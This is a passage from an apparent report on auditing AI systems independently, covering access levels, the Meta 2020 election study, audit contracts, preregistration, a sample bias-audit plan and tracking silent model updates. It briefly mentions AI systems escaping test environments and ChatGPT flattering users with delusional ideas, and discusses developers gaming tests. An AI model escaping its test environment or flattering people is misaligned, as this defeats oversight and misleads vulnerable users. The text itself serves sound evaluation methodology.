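An AAL-1 auditor might say that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might say that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rule. Neither could rule out that the company had hidden something. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic resembled AAL-2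 in length and use of interviews, but METR examined the pace of research rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

### Deeper access and repeatability

Anyone with an account can repeat a test of a public chatbot, but few people can fine-tune an unreleased model or question the engineers who built it. Deeper access strengthens an audit's evidence but leaves fewer people able to check it, and the company decides who they are. Brundage and colleagues set a realistic standard for such work. Other auditors with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions.

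An auditor can reduce this trade-off by repeating part of the work in public. Suppose the chatbot, tested inside the company, refuses 86% of the requests with its filter on and 60% with the filter off. The auditor can send the same requests through the public service and release those replies with its scoring rule. Outsiders still can't check the 60% figure, but if they also get about 86% from the public service, they have some reason to trust the auditor's counting, though not its skill at fine-tuning or interviewing.

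### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram study

A study of social media shows how much can go wrong even when the researchers are independent and free to publish. In 2020, Meta and a group of outside academics began to study how Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, affected that year's US presidential election. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project for more than 500 hours and described it in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

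Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They had the final say over research design, methods and interpretation. Meta could refuse anything that threatened users' privacy or broke its legal obligations, and it also ruled out experiments with newly invented features. The academics never held the raw data on individual users, but they could read the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen. Meta supplied 12 co-authors for the paper on Facebook's news feed but had no right to approve it before publication, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as having "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

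Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, the academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After the journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that it could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the platform experiments first, which they expected to show the smallest effects. Those experiments were also easier to analyse, so there was an innocent reason for the order.

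The first four papers came out in July 2023. In one experiment, showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on their attitudes, according to University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the findings.

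The news feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The researchers had preregistered it, recording their plan in advance. They showed a random group of Facebook users the newest posts first and compared this feed with the one that Facebook's algorithm arranged for everyone else. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithm's feed, so the algorithm seemed to protect users against misinformation.

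In September 2024, however, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election. These "break-glass" measures, as Meta called them, were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud, among other things, and they altered the feed that served as the experiment's comparison. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They concluded that the temporary changes might account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

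A rough calculation suggests how much the changes affected the result. If they caused the whole 24% fall, affected only the algorithm's feed, and applied from 3 November to the end of the experiment, the gap would have been about 32% without them. The algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin. This figure is uncertain because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, whereas the original study counted posts by users whom others had reported at least twice, and because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the ranking changes from that of everything else that happened after the election.

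Some of the changes also ended before the experiment did. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, reports that the public has descriptions of only 12 of the 63 measures, from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Meta stopped demoting posts with voter-fraud keywords on 30 November and dropped other measures in early December. The comparison feed therefore changed at least twice during the experiment, although it was treated as a single feed.

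The researchers replied that their conclusions stood. They agreed that readers should not apply the results to algorithms used at other times, and said they had warned in the paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta told *Science*, which had published the paper, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner told the journal's editor, Holden Thorp, that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Thorp saw no need for a correction but wrote an editorial to alert people citing the paper to the concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of such partnerships, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the changes.

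I think the objection is fair whether or not Meta told the researchers enough. Readers needed to know that the comparison feed had changed, and they couldn't learn that from a general warning about other ranking systems. The preregistration could not have helped, because it bound only the researchers. Bagchi and colleagues observe that platforms don't register major changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew about a study could change its algorithm to look better, though they don't claim that Meta did so.

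### Terms to settle before testing

An AI auditor can guard against the same problem through a contract that requires the company to report every change it makes to the model, its filters and its settings during the audit. At the end, the company should confirm in writing that the list is complete. A false statement would then breach the contract, whereas in 2020 silence may not have broken any rule.

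The time allowed should run from the day the access works. The auditor should calculate beforehand whether it can finish its tests in that time under the rate limit, which caps how many requests it may send. Sending 500 prompts 20 times each under four settings takes 40,000 requests. At 1,000 a day, that takes 40 days, longer than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues treat as a minimum. They also warn that a model may change a great deal in the weeks before release, so an auditor that starts early may test a version that customers never use.

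Confidentiality clauses should state what is secret and for how long. Brundage and colleagues report that most AI assessments take place under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. OpenAI, however, has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing.

The company has a legitimate interest in seeing a draft, because auditors make mistakes and may not recognise a trade secret. It should have a fixed period to correct factual errors and request redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the company's objections along with the auditor's answers, and sending disputes over redaction to arbitration. The contract should also say that the auditor may publish if the company misses the deadline, so that the company cannot block a report by never finishing its review.

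The right to publish unwelcome findings should cover audits that end early. If the auditor announces the audit at the start, the company can't withdraw unnoticed, as companies could have in METR's pilot. The auditor also needs to be free to say what the company refused to show it. Under financial auditing standards, auditors who can't get enough evidence must say so in their opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

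Last, the contract should allow a second team to check the audit. It can require the company to keep the tested version, the logs and the auditor's working environment for, say, two years, and to admit another qualified team on the same terms. Somebody other than the company should decide which teams qualify. Provision for a second team is probably the hardest term to win, since the company bears the cost and can gain little except a correction in its favour.

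All of these terms depend on bargaining power, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that auditors have very little, because a company that dislikes their conditions can refuse to work with them. The companies' promise in the White House accord to hire an auditor helps a little, but each company can still choose the one with the least demanding conditions.

### Testing without the company's agreement

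Researchers who have no contract with the company must use ordinary accounts, and the terms of service often forbid the testing they want to do. A researcher who requests 500 phishing emails as a test looks much like a fraudster. The company might close the account after the first 200 requests, or threaten to sue when the researcher publishes the results.

Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a promise to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. It would have to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a suspension can end a study without any legal action. In return, testers would follow published rules, report dangerous flaws responsibly, and not misuse or take sensitive information. Companies can put this promise in their terms of service without waiting for a law, as many already do for people who report security flaws in software.

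Hired auditors may need protection too. An auditor's fee is far smaller than the damages a frontier AI company could claim if a critical report hurt its share price, so a sensible auditor might decline to audit the riskiest systems. But Brundage and colleagues oppose blanket immunity, which could leave nobody liable for a harm the audit should have caught.

### Protecting both sides' secrets

A company that grants a safe harbour will want to know that testers are keeping to its rules. The obvious way to find out is to watch what they send, but then the company sees the test items, which the auditor may need to keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues define this as a mutual privacy problem. If P is what a party wants to keep private and R is what it needs from the other, then for a model owner M and an evaluator E the problem exists when

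P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅.

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The phishing auditor might want to know how the company's filter works, while the company wants to see the auditor's unpublished requests.

An auditee that knows a test too well can cheat on it. Volkswagen's software recognised the official US emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI company wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Some test makers hold items back for this reason. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. Some companies offer certain customers a setting under which they store no data, but outsiders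 may have no way to verify that the data isn't stored.

Most proposals for safer access protect only the company. Casper and colleagues suggest remote interfaces that let auditors run white-box tests without copying the weights, or secure rooms on the company's premises. In both cases the test items pass through the company's computers. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but the designs published so far assume that the company can see the whole audit.

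A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip, could protect both parties. The company would load its model, the auditor would load its questions, and only the agreed results would come out. In an early demonstration, the evaluator could still see the model's architecture, and the method worked only for standard benchmark tests. Brundage and colleagues report a trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used only small models not in commercial use. A neutral intermediary that sees everything would require no new technology, but both sides would have to trust it.

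Until such methods work on large models, auditors mostly have to rely on promises. A company can agree not to view, keep or train on the test items without permission. The auditor can also plant distinctive strings of text among the items. If a later model reproduces those strings, the auditor can tell that it was trained on the test.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the company to help the auditors. METR, then part of an organisation called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic said afterwards that it could have helped the team find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could give auditors more information and access instead of looking at their tests. The auditors would then waste some time rediscovering what the company already knows, but that seems acceptable if it keeps them independent.

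### Legal rights of access in the European Union

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed official statement of what evaluators should get, but it binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators should also receive information such as the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), training data and earlier test results where the risk and the method justify it. Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring at least AL1, but acknowledge that its wording is open to dispute.

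Under Measure 3.5 of the code, signatories are to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning, for monitoring after release. The measure also includes a limited safe harbour, in which signatories agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators meet certain conditions. But each company decides which applicants to admit, so a researcher it turns away gets neither the access nor the protection.

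The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger right. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Other researchers cannot use the article to demand access.

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data, though it covers very large online platforms and search engines rather than AI models as such. Under Article 40, a national regulator can approve researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The platform must then give them data for studying systemic risks in the EU. A team studying a European election could request records of ranking changes without depending on Meta's goodwill. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. In 2024, Bagchi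 and colleagues were hopeful about the law only "if properly enforced".

Article 40 gives researchers data but not permission to run experiments, such as showing a random group of users a chronological feed. For those, they would still need the platform's help or a way to change the feeds themselves. In *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, Tucker and Allen (2025) respond to a study that re-ordered people's feeds without the platform's help. Tucker was one of the two academics who led the outside team in the Meta study. In AI, the nearest equivalent to such independent experiments is testing through ordinary customer accounts, which requires no negotiation but provides only black-box access.

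## Writing the plan before testing

An auditor with access to a system could start testing immediately and decide later how to score and interpret the replies. Many social scientists worked this way until large replication projects showed how many results in their fields did not hold up.

### The replication projects

In the best known of these projects, published in 2015, a group of about 270 researchers called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from leading psychology journals with new participants. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that 97% of the original studies had found statistically significant results, meaning results that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the replications did, and the effects they found were about half as large. The samples were large enough that about 90% of the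 replications should have succeeded if the original effect sizes had been right.

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) was a larger project, whose results came out in *Nature* in 2026. The Center for Open Science's *Assessing Research Practice* describes tests of hundreds of findings across the social and behavioural sciences. One SCORE team retested 274 claims from 164 papers with new data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that about half showed the original pattern, and that the effects were typically less than half their original size. Another team asked independent researchers to reanalyse the original data from 100 studies in any way they could justify. Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% came close to the original figure.

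The reanalyses may be the more worrying result for an auditor. Competent people with the same data and question got different figures because they made different reasonable choices, and a reader of the original study would have seen only one of those figures.

### How a choice of analyses misleads

Suppose a company sells a program that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. To test whether it treats applicants differently because of their names, an auditor compares its recommendations for names common among Black Americans and names common among white Americans in each of 20 occupations. Even if the program treats both groups the same, each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of them shows a significant difference is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive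 is 64%. That chance is lower if the tests are correlated, for instance because the same applications appear in several of them. If all 20 tests are identical, it is 5%.

An auditor who reports all 20 comparisons doesn't mislead readers, because they can see that luck alone would produce about one alarm in 20. The auditor can also set a stricter threshold for each comparison. If a difference counts only when chance would produce it less than 0.25% of the time, the risk of any false alarm among the 20 returns to about 5%. The report becomes misleading if it mentions only the one occupation that stood out.

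An auditor who wants to please the company can use the same freedom to avoid finding a difference. Suppose the assistant does favour white names, and any one reasonable analysis has an 80% chance of detecting it. With five independent analyses to choose from, the chance that at least one misses the difference is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Missing a real difference is still probably the greater danger in an audit, because the company usually pays the auditor.

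This can happen even when an auditor is honest and runs only one analysis. The auditor may look at the data and choose the comparison that seems most sensible, without realising that different data would have made a different comparison seem sensible. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

Vaccaro showed how many ways there can be to run one test of a language model. The test concerned anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ran from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from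 the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and truthfully reported that all of them showed human-like anchoring. A reader who saw only those three couldn't tell whether the finding was general or depended on which models were picked. Some of the spread comes from real differences between the models, so the range overstates how much the analysis alone can change a result.

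In psychology, the cost of recruiting people limits how many versions of a study a researcher can try. Another version of a chatbot test costs pennies, takes seconds and need not appear in the report. The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration therefore has little point for such experiments. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, that researchers need a written commitment more when cost no longer restrains them. For audits of closed models, Vaccaro has the better argument. Few outsiders will bother to try the alternatives themselves, even if re-runs are cheap, and nobody can once the company withdraws the version.

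### Preregistration, registered reports and openness levels

Researchers preregister a study by filing their question, method and planned analysis in a dated record that nobody can alter, before they know the results. An archive such as the Open Science Framework can keep the record private until they are ready to publish, and readers can then compare the report with the plan. Researchers may depart from the plan if they say where and why, and may add analyses they thought of later if they label them exploratory. Medicine adopted preregistration before psychology did. The US register of clinical trials opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries.

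With a registered report, a journal also sends the plan to reviewers before the study begins. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are. Reviewers can correct a weak design before it is used, and a striking result no longer improves the researcher's chance of publication. An audit contract can do much the same by requiring an independent reviewer to approve the plan and guaranteeing the right to publish.

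The Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, proposed by a multidisciplinary committee in 2015 and updated in 2025, let journals choose how much to ask of authors. At level 1, authors disclose whether they preregistered the study or shared their data. At level 2, they post the plan or the data where others can find them. At level 3, an independent party confirms that the material is there and complete. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts this scheme and adds a fourth level, at which other researchers recompute the results, analyse the data differently or collect new data. An audit report that says "we followed a preregistered plan" without linking to the plan reaches only level 1.

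### Whether the reforms work

The strongest evidence concerns registered reports. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 of them in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Part of that gap may arise because researchers use the format for ideas they already doubt. Still, a 96% success rate is hard to believe in any field that tests uncertain ideas.

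The evidence for preregistration without a journal's promise to publish is weaker. Vaccaro cites three studies as early signs that preregistered work reports smaller effects and more null results. But one of them, by Olmo van den Akker and colleagues, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered and found no difference in the share of positive results or in effect sizes, though the preregistered studies tended to have larger samples. An auditor who wants the benefits seen with registered reports should therefore probably copy the outside review and the promise to publish, as well as the dated plan.

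These practices are also still rare. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues examined 200 psychology articles from 2022 and found that 7% had a preregistration. AI evaluators have barely begun to use them. In *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration, partly to speed up its work. But they find that the largest developers' recent reports on new models include very little about why the developers chose their tests, or whether they ran others and left them out.

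Supporters of the reforms have also made mistakes in applying them. In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new discoveries from four laboratories using preregistration, large samples and open materials replicated 86% of the time, and they credited those practices for the high rate. Joseph Bak-Coleman, whose criticism of evaluators' independence was discussed earlier, and Berna Devezer objected that the team had preregistered the individual experiments but not the analysis behind the main claim. The project also had no comparison group of laboratories working without the reforms. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Protzko's team accepted that its statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the journal's other criticisms.

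An auditor could easily repeat this mistake by registering ten separate tests and deciding afterwards how to combine their results into a verdict. The plan also has to specify how the results will determine the report's main conclusion.

### A plan for the hiring assistant

Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, the evaluator files the final report with the plan and explains every departure from it. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with five existing evaluations and one invented one, so it still needs a trial on audits whose results are not yet known.

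The plan below covers the main decisions for the hiring assistant. All the figures are invented. Economists have long used this design, sending employers matching applications under different names.

| Item | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The company says that the assistant recommends equally qualified applicants at the same rate, whatever their names |
| Population of uses | US employers filling entry-level office jobs, in English, with the assistant's default settings |
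| Quantity estimated | The percentage of applications recommended for interview under white-sounding names, minus the percentage for the same applications under Black-sounding names |
| Test items | 1,500 applications, each under one name of each kind; 40 names of each kind, assigned at random; three wordings of the employer's instructions, with 500 applications for each |
| Scoring rule | "Recommended" means that the reply advises an interview without conditions; two scorers work from replies with the names removed |
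| Version | The exact dated version and settings, written out in full |
| Number of runs | One for each application and name, or 3,000 requests over three days, with both halves of a pair sent within the same hour |
| Exclusions | None; the auditor re-sends a failed request once, then counts a missing answer as "not recommended" |
| Threshold for an adverse finding | A gap of at least three percentage points in either direction, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero |
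| Threshold for supporting the claim | The whole interval lies between −3 and +3 points; any result that meets neither threshold is inconclusive |
| If the model changes midway | Stop, report the completed part separately, and start again on the new version |

The claim and the population come first because they determine what the other items should be. UK AISI reports that government AI institutes agree that evaluators must state what they are testing for before they design or run a test. The institutes have not yet settled how to test whole systems, as opposed to the models inside them. Here the auditor should test the assistant as employers use it, including the software that reads the applications, because a badly built product could still give unfair recommendations even if the model inside it is fair. The population also limits what the auditor may conclude, so a good result for office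 jobs would not show that the assistant treats applicants for nursing or senior management jobs fairly.

Before settling the other items, the auditor needs a small pilot. Vaccaro would require the plan to disclose every pilot, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried. Trying fifteen wordings is often good practice, but the researcher may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer. The auditor of the hiring assistant can avoid this problem by sending 200 applications, twice each, with initials instead of names. The auditor would then learn whether the assistant recommends nearly everybody, which would leave little room for a gap, without learning anything about the gap itself. The auditor can commit in the plan to using weaker applications from a reserve set if more than 90% of the pilot applications succeed.

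The pilot also helps to set the sample size. Suppose the two replies to the same application disagree 10% of the time by chance. If names make no difference, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.10 ÷ *n*) for *n* pairs. With 1,000 pairs it is one percentage point, and the 95% interval extends about two points either side of the estimate. The whole interval then fits between −3 and +3 only if the estimated gap is no more than about one point, and a fair assistant would meet that condition only 70% of the time. With 1,500 pairs, it would do so about 91% of the time. An assistant with a true gap of five points would receive an adverse finding about 99% of the time, and one with a gap of exactly three points about half the time. These figures assume that the pairs are independent. A company and its auditor should discuss whether these odds are acceptable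 before either knows the result.

The threshold is the easiest part of the plan to adjust after seeing the results. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination. If the assistant recommends 50% of the applications under white names, the rate for Black names could fall to 40% and still meet this standard. An auditor who found a gap of six points could fail the assistant under the three-point threshold or pass it under the four-fifths rule, and could defend either choice.

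*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter statistical test than usual for new claims about AI's effects, with a 0.5% risk of a false alarm instead of 5%. This makes sense for research papers, because an early false result can mislead a young field for years. In an audit, the stricter test also makes real faults harder to detect, and the auditor would need about 70% more data to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same fault. When data are limited, the auditor has to weigh the harm of accusing a fair company against the harm of clearing an unfair one, and should record its reasons in the plan.

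Rules for missing answers can decide the result of an audit. If the assistant gave no usable answer for 60 applications under Black names and 15 under white names, the difference of 45 would be 3% of the 1,500. An auditor who dropped these failures as technical errors could hide a difference as large as the threshold. Counting them as "not recommended" fits the purpose of the audit, because an applicant is unlikely to get an interview if the assistant gives no usable answer.

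The plan uses three wordings of the instructions to answer the objection that any single test is arbitrary. Vaccaro suggests that researchers register a set of variations, with a rule for combining them, and report every one. In this plan the headline figure is the average over the three wordings, and the report also gives the result for each. If the auditor uses another language model to score the replies, the plan should specify the model's version, its exact instructions and what happens when it disagrees with a human scorer. The auditor can also write the analysis code in advance and run it on made-up data. A study cited in the trial guidelines found serious coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code. Errors are easier to correct impartially before anyone knows which side they favour.

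If the company updates the model on the second day, sending both halves of each pair within an hour protects the comparison, because nearly every pair will fall entirely before or after the update. The comparison feed in the 2020 Facebook study changed during the experiment, and the study had no such rule to separate the periods before and after the change.

Auditors will still run into problems they did not foresee when writing the plan. If they change the plan in response, they should record the date, the change, the reason and whether they had already seen any results. If the change affects the main figure, the report should give that figure with and without the change.

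### Measuring the effect on recruiters

The plan above measures what the assistant recommends, but recruiters might ignore its advice, correct for it, or trust it so much that they stop reading the applications. To find out how the assistant affects recruiters' decisions, an auditor needs to run a randomised trial, giving the assistant to some recruiters at random and not to others.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for such trials, drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Many apply to the trial with recruiters. It should have one main outcome, chosen in advance, such as the gap in interview invitations between the two kinds of name. Both groups should use the same screens, apart from the recommendations, so that the effect of a better layout is not mistaken for the effect of AI. The company should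 keep the same version running throughout. Recruiters without the assistant may quietly consult their own chatbot, so the auditor should track what they use. The main analysis should count all recruiters in the group they were randomly assigned to. Otherwise, the most overworked recruiters might move themselves into the AI group and distort the comparison.

The auditor should also set numerical rules for pausing or stopping the trial. Without them, the auditor could end the trial when the gap happened to look small, or keep going until it looked large.

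Such a trial can become expensive. It tests whether the gap between names is wider among recruiters who have the assistant than among those who don't, which means comparing two differences. According to the guidelines, testing this kind of effect, called an interaction, takes about four times the sample needed for a simple effect. An audit with too few recruiters would probably find no effect even if the assistant made decisions less fair, and the company could present that result as reassurance. The plan should therefore state the smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect.

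The individual parts of the guidelines have long histories in other fields, but nobody has yet shown that following the whole set improves AI studies. The paper says that experts should review and pilot the guidelines before anyone relies on them for policy.

### What evaluators have agreed on

If every auditor chooses its own items, scoring rule and threshold, even well-planned audits will be hard to compare. A Delphi study is one way to settle on common practices. Experts answer the same questions over several rounds, usually anonymously, and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Anonymity keeps an expert's status or shyness from affecting how much their opinion counts, and the organisers can see where views converge.

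*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices that supplied material for a Delphi study on consensus standards. Two reviewers worked on each step, but by its own account the review relied on highly cited work and may have under-represented newer or less popular views. In June 2026, a group called Evals-Consensus published guidance based on a Delphi process, probably the same one, and a public consultation. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, and that individuals and organisations from several sectors signed a statement of support. In Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, David Manheim, head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, discusses some failures that such standards should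 prevent, including unclear reports and developers who train their models to the test.

A company can sign a statement in favour of good documentation and still disagree with its auditor on questions such as who sets the threshold and who sees the plan before testing. Published proposals already differ on who should see the plan. Vaccaro wants researchers to commit to it publicly. Carro and colleagues, two of whom work at the EU's AI Office, would also accept a private registration that only a review board or another trusted party can read. Companies might prefer to see the plan early so that they can object to a bad test, but an auditor who suspects that the company will prepare for the test has a reason to withhold the plan.

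Official guidance does not settle these questions either. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from the international network of government AI institutes, advises third-party evaluators on designing a protocol. It does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, the parts of the hiring plan where an auditor has the most freedom. It also excludes attempts to break a system's safeguards, including automated tests of refusals like the one in the phishing example.

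### Faults that nobody planned for

Many of the most important discoveries about AI systems have been surprises. No plan for testing a chatbot would have listed the escapes from test environments that several companies reported in 2026. An auditor who only worked through a checklist would miss such faults, and the company could fairly say it had passed.

An auditor can still explore the data after writing a plan. Suppose the auditor of the hiring assistant notices in the replies that the gap seems to come almost entirely from customer-facing jobs. It should report this, call it exploratory and say how many other patterns it looked for. It can then write a second, shorter plan and test the assistant on 1,000 new applications for customer-facing jobs. If the gap appears again, the finding is no longer exploratory. If the auditor knows it won't have time for a second round, it can set aside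 a third of the applications at the start and leave those replies unread until it has chosen a pattern to test.

A plan is most useful when the finding is a rate, a comparison or a claim that a fault is absent. A single working phishing email proves that a chatbot can write one, so that finding needs no second round of testing. But if the hiring assistant accepts an application under a white name and rejects it under a Black one, that doesn't prove the name made the difference, because 10% of identical applications get different answers anyway.

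Auditors who report finding no dangerous behaviour need to plan their searches more than they usually do. "We searched for dangerous behaviour and found none" could describe an afternoon's work or a year's. Before exploring, the auditor can write down who will search, for how many hours, with which tools and for what kinds of harm, while leaving the testers free to follow any lead. Carro and colleagues argue that even attempts to break a system should aim to estimate its risk, based on how likely and how harmful each problem is, rather than just collect as many problems as possible. That would make two such searches easier to compare, although nobody knows how to assign a believable probability to an attack that only one tester has found.

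If exploration turns up something that could hurt people soon, the auditor should tell the company at once. The planned tests can continue, but if the company fixes the fault, the rule for a change of model applies.

### Keeping the plan from the company

A company that reads the plan can prepare for the test. Publishing the question can encourage useful changes. If the makers of the hiring assistant learn that an auditor will look for bias by name, they might remove names from every application before the model sees them, which would benefit real applicants. But publishing the test items would also let them recognise the auditor's 80 names and treat only those fairly, and the audit would then clear an assistant that is still unfair to everyone else.

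The auditor can publish the question, the population and the dates, and seal the rest of the plan. To seal it, the auditor can give it to a trusted outsider, or run the file through a standard program that turns it into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single comma in the file would produce a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. The auditor publishes the string before testing and the file afterwards. Anybody can then run the file through the same program and check that it produces the published string.

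A dishonest auditor could seal ten plans with different thresholds and reveal only the one that suited the results. A registry can prevent this by numbering every plan an auditor deposits and opening all of them on dates fixed in advance. A sealed plan also misses early criticism. Carro and colleagues point out that when reviewers can demand changes, researchers find it harder to pass off a finished study as a new plan, because they can't change work they have already done. An auditor can keep the plan secret and still have it reviewed if the reviewers are bound by confidentiality and have no ties to the company.

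The seal protects the test items only until testing begins, which is another reason to finish within three days. A company determined to cheat might still react within hours, and only a longer series of fresh tests would reveal the cheating.

Because re-running a chatbot test is cheap, an auditor could also run the whole test first and register the plan afterwards. Vaccaro's template includes a declaration that the researchers have not begun collecting data, but a dishonest researcher could make it falsely. Closed models may offer better evidence, because the company's service normally logs the date of every request. If the auditor agrees in advance to let an independent reviewer inspect the log for the auditor's account, the reviewer can check whether testing began before the date on the plan. The log would not show tests the auditor ran from an undeclared account.

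## Establishing which version of the model was tested

The plan for the hiring assistant specifies an exact dated version and requires the auditor to stop if the model changes during the audit. To follow the plan, the auditor has to know what a version name covers and detect changes the company doesn't announce.

### What sits behind a model's name

A commercial chatbot's reply depends mostly on the model's weights, but the company usually adds a system prompt and filters that block certain requests or replies. A router may send each request to one of several models, and the model may have tools such as web search. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each word is, and serving software runs the model on the company's computers. A change in any of these can alter how often the chatbot refuses requests.

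Companies often offer the same model in two forms. Programmers send it requests from their own software through a developer interface, or API. Most other people use a consumer product such as the ChatGPT website. Auditors mostly test the API because they can automate their tests and control more of the settings.

| Component | Developer interface | Consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Customer can usually pick a dated version | Company picks the version and can switch it |
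| System prompt | Customer writes one; the company may add to it | Company writes it and usually keeps it secret |
| Filters | Company sets them | Company sets them, sometimes more strictly |
| Routing | Company decides; replies don't reveal the route | Company decides, sometimes message by message |
| Tools and memory | Customer mostly decides | Often on by default |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Customer controls some | Company controls most |
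| Serving software and hardware | Company can change them at any time | Company can change them at any time |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls an update silent if it materially affects what users experience and the company doesn't disclose it. A new filter or system prompt counts even if the weights stay the same, and system prompts can change without anyone intending it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

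A result from the developer interface may not hold for the consumer product. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the developer interface and half on the ChatGPT website. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Research assistants graded the replies for good behaviour, such as pushing back, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery. ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for bad behaviour through the developer interface as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 differed less and behaved somewhat worse on the website, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction to results from the developer interface.

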